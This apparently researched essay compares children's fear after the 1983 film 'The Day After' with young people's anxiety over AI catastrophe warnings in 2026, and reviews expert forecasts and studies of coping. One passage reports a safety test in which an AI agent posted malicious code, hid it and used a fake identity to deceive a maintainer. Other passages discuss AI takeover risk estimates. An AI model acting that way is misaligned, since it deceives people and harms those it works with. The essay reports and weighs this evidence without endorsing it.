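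Ten days after the film, Nelson and Slem's viewers were still more anxious about nuclear war than before it. This is compatible with the 72-hour result, because the two studies measured different things. A person's sleep and mood can recover within three days while they still report more anxiety about nuclear war than before.

The evidence beyond ten days is mostly anecdotal. Six months later, journalists gathered high school students from New York and the Chicago area. One said the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in deciding how to vote, while a 12-year-old called it "just a flop in our school". The psychologist Richard Zweigenhaft surveyed students in 1982 and again in 1984, a year after the film. The later group knew more about some facts of nuclear weapons but no more about the politics behind them. Students had also been exposed to two years of other news between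 the surveys, so the film may have had little to do with this gain in knowledge.

### What the studies found about children

The most useful study of children, *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner, 1986), predicted that older children would be more upset than younger ones, because young children react mainly to how things look and older children to what they mean. A preschool child sees a bright cloud and some people with sores, while a 15-year-old understands that everyone in the city is dead and that a real attack could come any day.

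The researchers telephoned a random sample of parents of 3- to 18-year-olds the night after the broadcast. The parents' answers fitted the prediction, but also suggested that the film had not upset children very much overall. Education Week's *What Scares Children?* (1996) reports 161 parents and 73 children who had watched. When asked whether anything in recent months had upset their children more, parents of the younger ones named *Bambi*, *Charlotte's Web* and the Count, the vampire puppet on *Sesame Street*.

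The advice to keep under-12s away from the film was therefore aimed at the children who seem to have been least upset by it. A parent could still reasonably want to spare a seven-year-old the sight of mass graves. But teenagers needed at least as much attention, and an adult who assumed that a 16-year-old could cope with the film would have been wrong more often than one who assumed the same of a child under 12.

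This study has two limitations. It relied on parents' reports of their children's feelings, which teenagers are good at hiding. Parents who had forbidden the film were more likely to have found it upsetting, and if their children were like them, the most sensitive children may not have been among the 73.

In their paper *The Day After*, Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) questioned 126 children in the second to sixth grades, roughly ages 7 to 12. Their preliminary results suggested that fear of nuclear war changed in response to events and differed with children's stage of development. So younger children had some awareness of the threat, even if the film frightened them less.

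The average can also be low when a few children are badly frightened, and a sample of 73 could easily include none of them. Alexander Zaitchik was eight when he saw parts of the film from the top of the stairs while his family watched. He later wrote that he spent his ninth birthday party working out whether to run towards home or away from the blast. A 10-year-old girl who was apparently watching alone rang a Washington television station.

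Cantor's *Children's Fright Responses to Television and Films* describes a study in which 103 first-year university students were offered the same course credit whether or not they had ever had a lingering fright from a film or programme. Ninety-six said they had, although this meant writing a page about it and filling in a questionnaire. A quarter still felt some of the fear, on average more than ten years later. The students were recalling all sorts of films, and memory can exaggerate a fright, so the figures can't be applied to *The Day After*. But they do show that such fears can last, so a quiet hotline on the first night was weak evidence that every child was fine.

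### How the warnings of September 2026 spread

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. The story had already spread widely by the following afternoon, when MPR News published the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which noted that he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Early on Wednesday, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger had publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger led Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The same morning, the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026) put Coxon's end-of-the-decade deadline in its headline. That evening, Mills (2026) published an interview in *Scoop* in which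 Coxon said that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Mills also reported that Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic when he left. By the middle of the month, India's Free Press Journal had profiled him in *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

The post's 110 million views and the 80 to 100 million audience for *The Day After* are very different measures. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. Many of those people will have scrolled past in a second, whereas the film's audience sat through two hours.

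In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the phrase from the film's title through war games that the research organisation RAND ran in the 1990s. Lawson argues that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat simply because serious people are worried enough to rehearse them. This is a fair criticism of the reporting, although companies also have good reasons to rehearse for emergencies. A cyberattack would be far less serious than extinction, but a teenager who sees stories about both in one evening may well take them as the same warning.

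### A Sunday broadcast and a feed

Viewers knew in advance when *The Day After* would start, and the film had a clear end. ABC followed it with a live discussion, which the presenter Ted Koppel opened by assuring viewers that Kansas City and Moscow were still there. Teachers had lesson questions ready for Monday. No school could have written to parents before Coxon's post, and pupils' exposure to his warning had no set end. A pupil might see it on Tuesday night, a friend's video about it on Thursday and a joke about it the week after, each time without knowing whether anyone else in the class had seen the same thing.

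The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. If Schofield and Pavelchak were right about the publicity, much of what affected people in 1983 was also diffuse and lasted for weeks.

Parents could plan for a broadcast in a way they can't for a post on a teenager's phone, though the case of the girl who rang the television station shows that some didn't. An adult's absence matters because Cantor found that frightened children of every age mostly wanted sincere attention from a parent or another adult who looked after them. She also found that telling older children a dreadful event is improbable does little to calm them, so citing a low probability of catastrophe may not settle a child's fear of AI.

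Before ABC broadcast *The Day After* in 1983, editors removed shots, added a warning and dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles from the script. ABC also had a commercial interest in attracting viewers. It scheduled the film for one of the weeks in which ratings set the price of advertising, and the controversy brought in tens of millions more viewers than expected. Social media companies have a similar incentive, but their feeds rank posts largely by how people react to them. A post that frightens people into replying can therefore spread further, and no one decides whether it is suitable for a 13-year-old.

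The speakers have changed as well. In November 1983, the most prominent official speakers were people like Shultz, who told viewers that the government understood the danger and had a policy for preventing it. Independent scientists also spoke to the public directly. Powell describes how Carl Sagan presented nuclear winter to readers of *Parade* before publishing it in a scientific journal. Unlike Sagan, who did not build bombs, Coxon had helped to train the systems he was warning about. He had given up money to leave, and a colleague who stayed then agreed with him.

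Whether or not Coxon and Hubinger are right, they are hard for a parent to dismiss. In 1983 the people in charge could at least tell a frightened child that they had a plan, while a child who followed the exchange in 2026 heard from someone in charge of the problem that there was no plan yet.

### Repeated exposure

Studies of *The Day After* examined the effects of a single viewing, so they can't show what happens when a teenager meets a frightening claim every day for a month. Surveys of distressing news and adolescent anxiety mostly rely on correlations, so, like the cross-sectional studies of nuclear fear, they can't establish which came first. Social media make the order even harder to determine, because an anxious teenager who lingers over bad news may be shown more of it.

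Researchers could test whether the news itself does harm by randomly assigning some teenagers to mute posts about AI catastrophe for three weeks, then comparing the two groups' worry and sleep. The test would be imperfect because friends would still talk about the subject, and the 1983 household survey suggests that such talk matters. Showing people one upsetting clip and measuring their mood ten minutes later would be easier, but it would repeat what Daniel and colleagues did and reveal little about the effects of a month of scrolling.

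No published study appears to have measured young people's fear before and after the warnings of September 2026. Schofield and Pavelchak could start two weeks early because ABC had published a date, but Coxon published none in advance. The best remaining chance is a survey of teenagers that happened to be under way that week and included a suitable question. Researchers could compare those who answered before 8 September with those who answered after, much as Adams did within a single evening. Failing that, they could wait for the next film about AI catastrophe with an announced release date and survey pupils in schools a month before it opens, early enough to catch the publicity.

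## What experts judged likely, and how soon

A parent who tells a frightened child that everything will be all right is making a forecast, and how honestly the parent can make it depends on what experts know. Cold War experts knew far more about what nuclear weapons would do than about the chance of a war. AI experts in late 2026 disagree about how AI could kill people, how likely that is and how soon it might happen.

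### Nuclear war: known effects, unknown odds

By 1983, scientists had measured blast, heat and fallout in hundreds of test explosions, and doctors had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. A teacher who said that year that a nuclear war would kill millions of people was saying something undisputed.

Nobody had a comparable way to measure the chance of a war. President Kennedy later guessed that the chance during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) calls that view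 far from unusual for the time. Others expected peace to last because each side knew the other could strike back.

Experts also disagreed about civil defence. Supporters argued that evacuating cities and digging shelters could save tens of millions of lives. Opponents, including many doctors, replied that survivors would have almost no medical care and that such plans made a war look winnable. The duck-and-cover drill was partly sound, since getting under a desk can protect a child from flying glass some miles from an explosion, though not close to one.

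Scientists disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 1986, three years after Sagan's article in *Parade*, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated that the cooling would be much milder than the first studies had suggested.

An honest adult could therefore have told a child that the weapons were real, that a war would be terrible and that nobody knew how likely one was, but that both governments had strong reasons to avoid it.

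### Disagreement about how AI would kill people

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, hold one of the bleakest views. In *The Problem*, they argue that AI far more capable than people is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. They write that if anyone builds such AI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They also think governments can still prevent this.

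Some steps in the argument now have small real examples. Paul Christiano, who developed the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, described one in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that it came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. The agent then hid what it had done and created a second identity, which posed as a user and tried to persuade the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

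This is good evidence that an AI agent will sometimes deceive a person to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AI could overpower everyone who tried to stop it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that greater ability leads so directly to power over society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

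They give no probability of catastrophe, but they want society to become better able to withstand harm from AI, even if nobody has made the AI itself safe. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 and which compared AI to electricity and the internet. A parent who cites them to a child can say that catastrophe is not inevitable, but cannot truthfully say that they expect little to change.

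### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

News reports often confuse forecasts of when AI will be able to do something with forecasts of how likely it is to kill people or take power from them. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 can also expect it to cure diseases.

The best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its story of the near future, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race and AI kills most of humanity in 2030.

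In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast AI capabilities. They all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive "at some point in 2027", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

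Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent research group, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

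The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, got much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did happen, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25 per cent chance of its happening by 2039.

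The definitions cannot explain the gap, because beating top experts at almost everything is harder than beating a good professional. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, about six months before METR's estimate. Even during the survey, progress was faster than most of the panel expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

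But experts also disagree about whether AI that speeds up its own development will soon surpass people at everything else. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Many of the researchers believed AI would change the world more than any earlier technology because it would speed up its own development.

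Neither forecast includes a probability of extinction. Of the Institute's experts, 57.5 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. A child who hears "2027" needs to know that the date refers to a kind of AI and does not predict what that AI would do to people.

### Stated probabilities of catastrophe

In a September post, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then described it as a forecast for 2030. To a 14-year-old, the same number is much more frightening with a deadline of 2030 than with one of 2036.

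Christiano's public statements became more precise over the autumn. In September he spoke of "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On 9 November he opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

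He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge, as humans are now, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the takeover or soon after. Hubinger's forecast, by contrast, was about everyone dying.

A week later, Christiano said on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two statements are consistent if the risk grows after the first year. A steady 10 per cent a year would add up to only 27 per cent over three years. To reach 50 per cent, the risk would have to be about 25 per cent in each of the following two years. Christiano had told the Toronto audience that much of the risk was "further out", and he said on the podcast that the one-year figure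 would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. The forecast is about what AI could do, and Christiano treats a takeover as a separate event with a lower probability.

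The figures also depend on whom an expert is addressing. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years if he were advising them. In April 2024 he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%".

Shendruk lists more of these figures, from Anthropic head Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's more than 95 per cent. The estimates are hard to compare because the list doesn't state what period each one covers. Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign", which is fair, because nobody has data on past extinctions caused by AI. But the lack of data is also a reason to doubt a confident guess of zero, and informed people's guesses at least show how worried they are.

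### What AI researchers say when asked

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about one in seven of those it invited. This appears to be the most recent large survey to ask AI researchers for the odds of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

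Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the figure is too high. But researchers preoccupied with extinction may also have lacked time for a long questionnaire, which would make the figure too low, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

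AI researchers sounded much less alarmed when asked a different question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent put existential risks first. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation or surveillance this year. Teenagers' answers about nuclear war also depended on whether the question mentioned it.

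*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This result measures what they want done, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might want a slowdown because of a 2 per cent risk of extinction, or because of risks to jobs or elections.

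In a small tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median of any group among the 169 participants, at 4.75 per cent, and individual answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. Like the AI Impacts survey, these forecasts are now old, and nobody knows how the same people would answer after the advances of 2026.

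### The case that this is one more false alarm

Mueller, a political scientist, has argued for decades that people exaggerate threats to national security. His September 2026 essay lists predictions that did not come true. After the First World War, the expectation of gas attacks led a British prime minister to warn that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was near and unavoidable. The list also includes Morgenthau's prediction of a third world war and the 1982 best-seller *The Fate of the Earth*, which said that people would soon have to choose between giving up nuclear weapons and extinction.

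The examples show that eminent people can be confidently wrong about the end of the world, but they are less alike than they look in the list. The next European war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people even though armies hardly used gas. The 1982 book offered a choice, and governments then scrapped many of their weapons, though by no means all.

Mueller also approves of a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This hopeful reading of the Cold War assumes there was something dangerous to restrain. If arms treaties and leaders' caution helped prevent a war, the alarm may have been part of the reason there wasn't one.

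His point about the wording of AI warnings is stronger. Morgenthau risked his reputation by saying that nothing could prevent a war. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone is still alive. Because no single outcome short of extinction can discredit such a forecaster, the forecast is hard to test, though that doesn't make it false.

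The science writer Philip Ball criticizes the warnings on different grounds. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of geniuses whose inventions other people can't understand. He says journalists assumed that the people building AI must know best and asked too little about where the claims came from.

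Ball is right that being able to build an AI system does not make someone an expert on how societies respond to it. But the history in the essay weakens the charge that the industry imposed the story. It mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and notes that Hinton left Google to speak more freely. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable". Commercial motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they cannot show that it is wrong.

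### What forty years without a nuclear war can show

Forty years without nuclear war does not show that the risk was negligible. If the risk were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 40 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. This weakens an argument people often make to children, that everyone was afraid of nuclear war, it never happened, and so the fear of AI catastrophe will turn out the same way.

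| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 40 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Forty years of peace is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent and fairly good evidence against 5 per cent. It does little to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, because peace was more likely than war at either rate. Yet a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about a one-in-three chance of war over the forty years, and few parents would call that a false alarm. In Fiske's review, Americans also guessed that the chance of dying in a nuclear attack was about one in three.

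The risk varied from year to year, and it must have been far higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in, say, 1972. Counting only wars also leaves out near misses, such as the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a mistake.

Past survival is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Most nuclear wars would have left survivors who could see that the optimists had been wrong, but extinction would leave no one. So anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. The record of nuclear weapons also cannot show the safety of a different technology such as AI.

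### The case for alarm

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, also argues from past predictions but reaches the opposite conclusion. Bregman, a historian, used to side with people who called AI a con, then looked at how their forecasts had turned out. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by the prominent critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, had predicted in 2021, before ChatGPT, that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

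It makes sense to trust people more when their earlier forecasts came true, and this is a good reply to anyone who says that AI will stop improving. But Bregman concedes that the forecasters' correct predictions were about AI capabilities. They have no track record on catastrophe, because no forecast of extinction has reached its predicted date. Someone who correctly predicted chatbots could still be wrong about whether AI would try to kill people or be able to.

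The choice of opponents also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Zitron predicted that AI had peaked. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving but reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so Luu's count is not evidence against them.

AI progress is accelerating alarmingly, but Bregman exaggerates in writing that the world is running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast behind that claim, by Lifland and colleagues, put only AI's contribution to the speed of AI research five months ahead. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later update raised this to about 75 per cent.

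### Any day for decades, or within a few years

The risk of nuclear war rose and fell with politics, so no one could say in advance which year of a teenager's life would be most dangerous. A student in 1983 who feared the bomb had the same reason to revise for exams as a student in 1973. The fear also had no set end, so it could last into adulthood.

The periods given in warnings about AI cover the years when a young teenager will choose subjects, apply to university or start work. Someone who is 14 in late 2026 will be about 15 when the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best researchers, about 17 at the end of Christiano's three years and about 24 at the end of Hubinger's decade.

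A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is a risk of about 1 per cent a year, because ten years at 1.05 per cent leave a 90 per cent chance of survival. At a similar yearly risk of nuclear war, 40 years without one was still more likely than not, although extinction would be far worse than most nuclear wars. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of extinction before the 14-year-old turns 18 is about 4 per cent.

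Forecasters think the risk varies from year to year because it depends on AI that does not exist yet. They consider it low until such a system arrives, high during the months or years when people are learning whether they can control the system, and lower again if they succeed. Someone who expects that system in 2028 might put 8 of the 10 percentage points before the girl's eighteenth birthday. Someone who shares the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of around 2050 would put most of the risk after she turns 30.

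Even on Hubinger's figure, if it is only slightly above 10 per cent, she has almost a nine-in-ten chance of not being killed by AI before she is 24. It would be alarming for a government to accept that risk, but the risk is a poor reason for her to give up on school. The capability forecasts bear much more directly on the separate question of what kind of work will be available by then.

### When a named date passes

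Forecasters' dates have moved several times. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Few readers probably noticed the distinction, since the title names a year. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier, and the sharp change followed three months later. A family that followed these updates would have had some reason to relax in February and much more reason to worry in November.

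Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but a frightened teenager may think that the deadline keeps moving or that the experts are making them up.

A missed date should count more against a forecaster who called the event more likely. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best researchers, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about something they called likely. Humanity still being in charge in November 2029 would be only modest evidence against Christiano's 50 per cent estimate. Suppose a listener gave equal weight to Christiano's 50 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent, and development continued at full speed. After three safe years, the listener should still give Christiano's view about one chance in three of being right.

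Most people will probably judge more harshly than that, and may then take later warnings less seriously, even those with better evidence. The best-known study of a failed prediction, by the psychologist Leon Festinger and colleagues in the 1950s, reported that some members of a group expecting a flood became more eager to win converts after the date passed, but critics have disputed that account. Adults who had built their lives around a prophecy are also a poor guide to how a schoolchild who read a post would react.

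Snow's ten years ran out in 1970, but nobody seems to have studied how that affected people's fear. American teenagers' worry fell after 1986, but governments were negotiating over missiles and then scrapping them, so teenagers had news that explained why the danger was less. A teenager who sees a predicted date pass without such an explanation may be relieved, or may attach the fear to the next date.

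If everyone is still here in 2030, that won't prove the warnings were nonsense. Parents who use the deadline to reassure a 14-year-old by saying it will would be promising too much, and she would have to wait more than three years for the answer.

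## Studies of coping, political action and the sense of control

Adults who cannot promise a 14-year-old that AI will be safe sometimes suggest that she act, for example by joining a campaign or writing to her senator. They assume that a threat is easier to bear for people who act against it, or at least believe they could. Psychologists studying anti-nuclear activists in the 1980s, and later children worried about climate change, found that people who took action often worried more than those who didn't, though they tended to be less hopeless.

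### Why most people did little

In the mid-1980s, 77 per cent of Americans supported a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear weapons, but most did nothing to bring one about, not even sign a petition. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, found this unsurprising, because most people do little about any political issue. Americans also doubted that ordinary citizens could prevent a nuclear war. In her earlier review, Fiske compared the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it, believed she couldn't change the odds and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was denying reality.

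Peace campaigners tended to attribute inaction to denial. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) called inaction "objectively irrational" and attributed it to psychic numbing, in which people deaden a terror too great to feel. Fiske countered that doing nothing is rational if people are right that their efforts would make no difference. She also warned that psychologists who campaigned against nuclear weapons could too easily assume that everyone shared their urgency. Her explanation is more convincing because it doesn't assume a hidden terror in people who report little fear.

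Many people were similarly calm about AI in September 2026. *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026) describes personal trainers who wondered aloud whether the world was ending, decided within half a minute that it would be fine, and went back to shoulder presses. Oliver had watched *Threads*, a British drama about nuclear war, at 15 and gone to double maths the next morning.

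### Activists and everyone else

In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and worried about it more, but they were more likely to think people could prevent it. They felt more in control of their own lives and of politics. Other studies in Fiske's review found that activists were sometimes angrier and more anxious than other people but less hopeless. They also felt that family and friends supported their activism, which might account for some of the difference.

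Some people stayed calm without feeling in control. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought a nuclear war was likely and that nobody could prevent it, but they expected to live through it and reported little worry. They also felt they had little influence over their lives in general. An unpublished study that Fiske cited described "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was unpreventable and that they should do good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety, while supporters of disarmament reported the most. This preliminary evidence suggests that people can cope with a threat without believing they can change the outcome.

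Results for teenagers conflict. Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) studied 270 adolescents in the American Midwest and found that those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were the most sceptical that activism worked. In Toronto, students who were afraid almost every day were more likely than others to believe they could influence politics. Some teenagers may have become politically engaged because they were afraid, while others came to see politics as useless.

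None of these comparisons shows how activism affects people, because people who already feel capable are more likely to join. Suppose 40 of 100 teenagers who feel confident join a campaign, as do 10 of 100 who feel helpless. Even if campaigning changes nobody, 80 per cent of the campaigners will be confident, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Selection can also make activism look harmful if the most frightened people join.

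The best evidence on nuclear fear comes from the long German study, in which frightened teenagers who stayed out of the peace movement later had worse mental health than activists. Boehnke and Wong concluded that failing to act against a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. But at 14 the activists already had fewer worries about their own lives and more about the wider world, so the later gap may reflect an earlier advantage.

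### When looking for solutions goes with more distress

Problem-focused coping means dealing with a threat by learning about it or acting against it. This usually helps with problems a person can solve, such as a difficult exam, but a child can't solve climate change.

*How do children cope with global climate change?* (Ojala, 2012) analysed questionnaires completed by 293 Swedish 12-year-olds in late 2009. One group of statements measured problem-focused coping, such as thinking about what one could do, searching for information and talking to family and friends. A second group played the threat down, for example by calling it exaggerated. A third measured meaning-focused coping, in which people find trust, purpose or grounds for hope without denying the threat. One statement in this group was that more and more people were taking climate change seriously.

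*Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) repeated the study with 321 Swedish teenagers. The table shows how strongly each way of coping correlated with their anxious or depressed feelings in the past week, and with their belief that they could help, alone or with others. A minus sign means one falls as the other rises.

| Way of coping | Anxious or low feelings, age 12 | Anxious or low feelings, teenagers | Belief that one can help, age 12 | Belief that one can help, teenagers |
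|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-focused | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Meaning-focused | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Playing the threat down | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.36 |

Children who used more problem-focused coping felt more able to help but also somewhat worse. Among the 12-year-olds, the link between problem-focused coping and feeling worse almost disappeared when Ojala compared children who were equally worried about climate change. Both studies were cross-sectional, so they can't show whether looking for solutions made children worry or worried children went looking for solutions.

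Problem-focused coping was clearly linked to feeling bad among 12-year-olds who used little meaning-focused coping, but the link was too weak to distinguish from zero among those who used a lot. The pattern was similar for optimism about the climate. This is the best evidence that hope might protect children who take a threat seriously, but an easy-going temperament or a happy home could produce the same result. Among the teenagers, meaning-focused coping was associated with greater life satisfaction but not with anxious or low feelings.

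None of the problem-focused statements mentioned joining a group. A possible explanation for the distress, published by Tufts University, is that the studies predated the big youth climate demonstrations. Children were thinking about small everyday things they could do themselves, which may have put too heavy a burden on them.

A teenager who reads about AI safety every night is using problem-focused coping in Ojala's sense, and might well feel worse for it. She may also find it harder to feel the trust that Ojala measured. One of the meaning-focused statements was "I trust scientists to come up with a solution in the future", but some of the researchers closest to AI say they don't have a solution yet. The statement about more people taking the problem seriously is easier to apply to AI, and has clearly been true since September 2026.

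### Acting alone and acting together

A 2022 study led by Sarah Schwartz of Suffolk University in Boston compared collective and individual action among 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression among students who took no collective action, but the link was much weaker among those who joined advocacy groups or did similar work with others. Individual actions such as recycling did not weaken the link. The weaker link doesn't mean that none of the activists were depressed, although The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, wrote that the symptoms were "absent" among them.

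The study was cross-sectional, and other research contradicts its findings. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* found that people who took individual action were less distressed and those who took collective action were more distressed, and noted that an earlier study after severe bushfires had found the same. By contrast, the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, which describes research with groups of 650 to 3,000 teenagers, warns that environmentally friendly behaviour alone can increase distress, because no individual can solve the problem. It recommends strengthening young people's trust in what communities can do.

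For the British study *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (2026), Thompson, Curtin and colleagues recruited 151 environmental activists and volunteers and 90 other people. Participants were aged 16 to 35, with an average age of 27, and answered surveys at the start, after six months and after a year.

After adjustment for starting scores, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about climate change at six months than the comparison group. But they also had more hope, closer social ties and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and their wellbeing was 5.6 points higher on a scale from 7 to 35. After a year, they were less distressed about climate change than the comparison group, and the distress affected their daily lives less. Their wellbeing advantage had shrunk to 2.2 points (range 0.01 to 4.46), and the groups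 no longer differed clearly in symptoms of depression and anxiety.

These results fit the idea that campaigning is upsetting at first and rewarding later. However, the activists were already campaigning when the study began, so it is odd that they improved so much in the next six months. Only 127 of the 241 people answered the final survey. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for background differences between those who stayed and those who left, but this would not fully correct the results if activists left because they had burned out.

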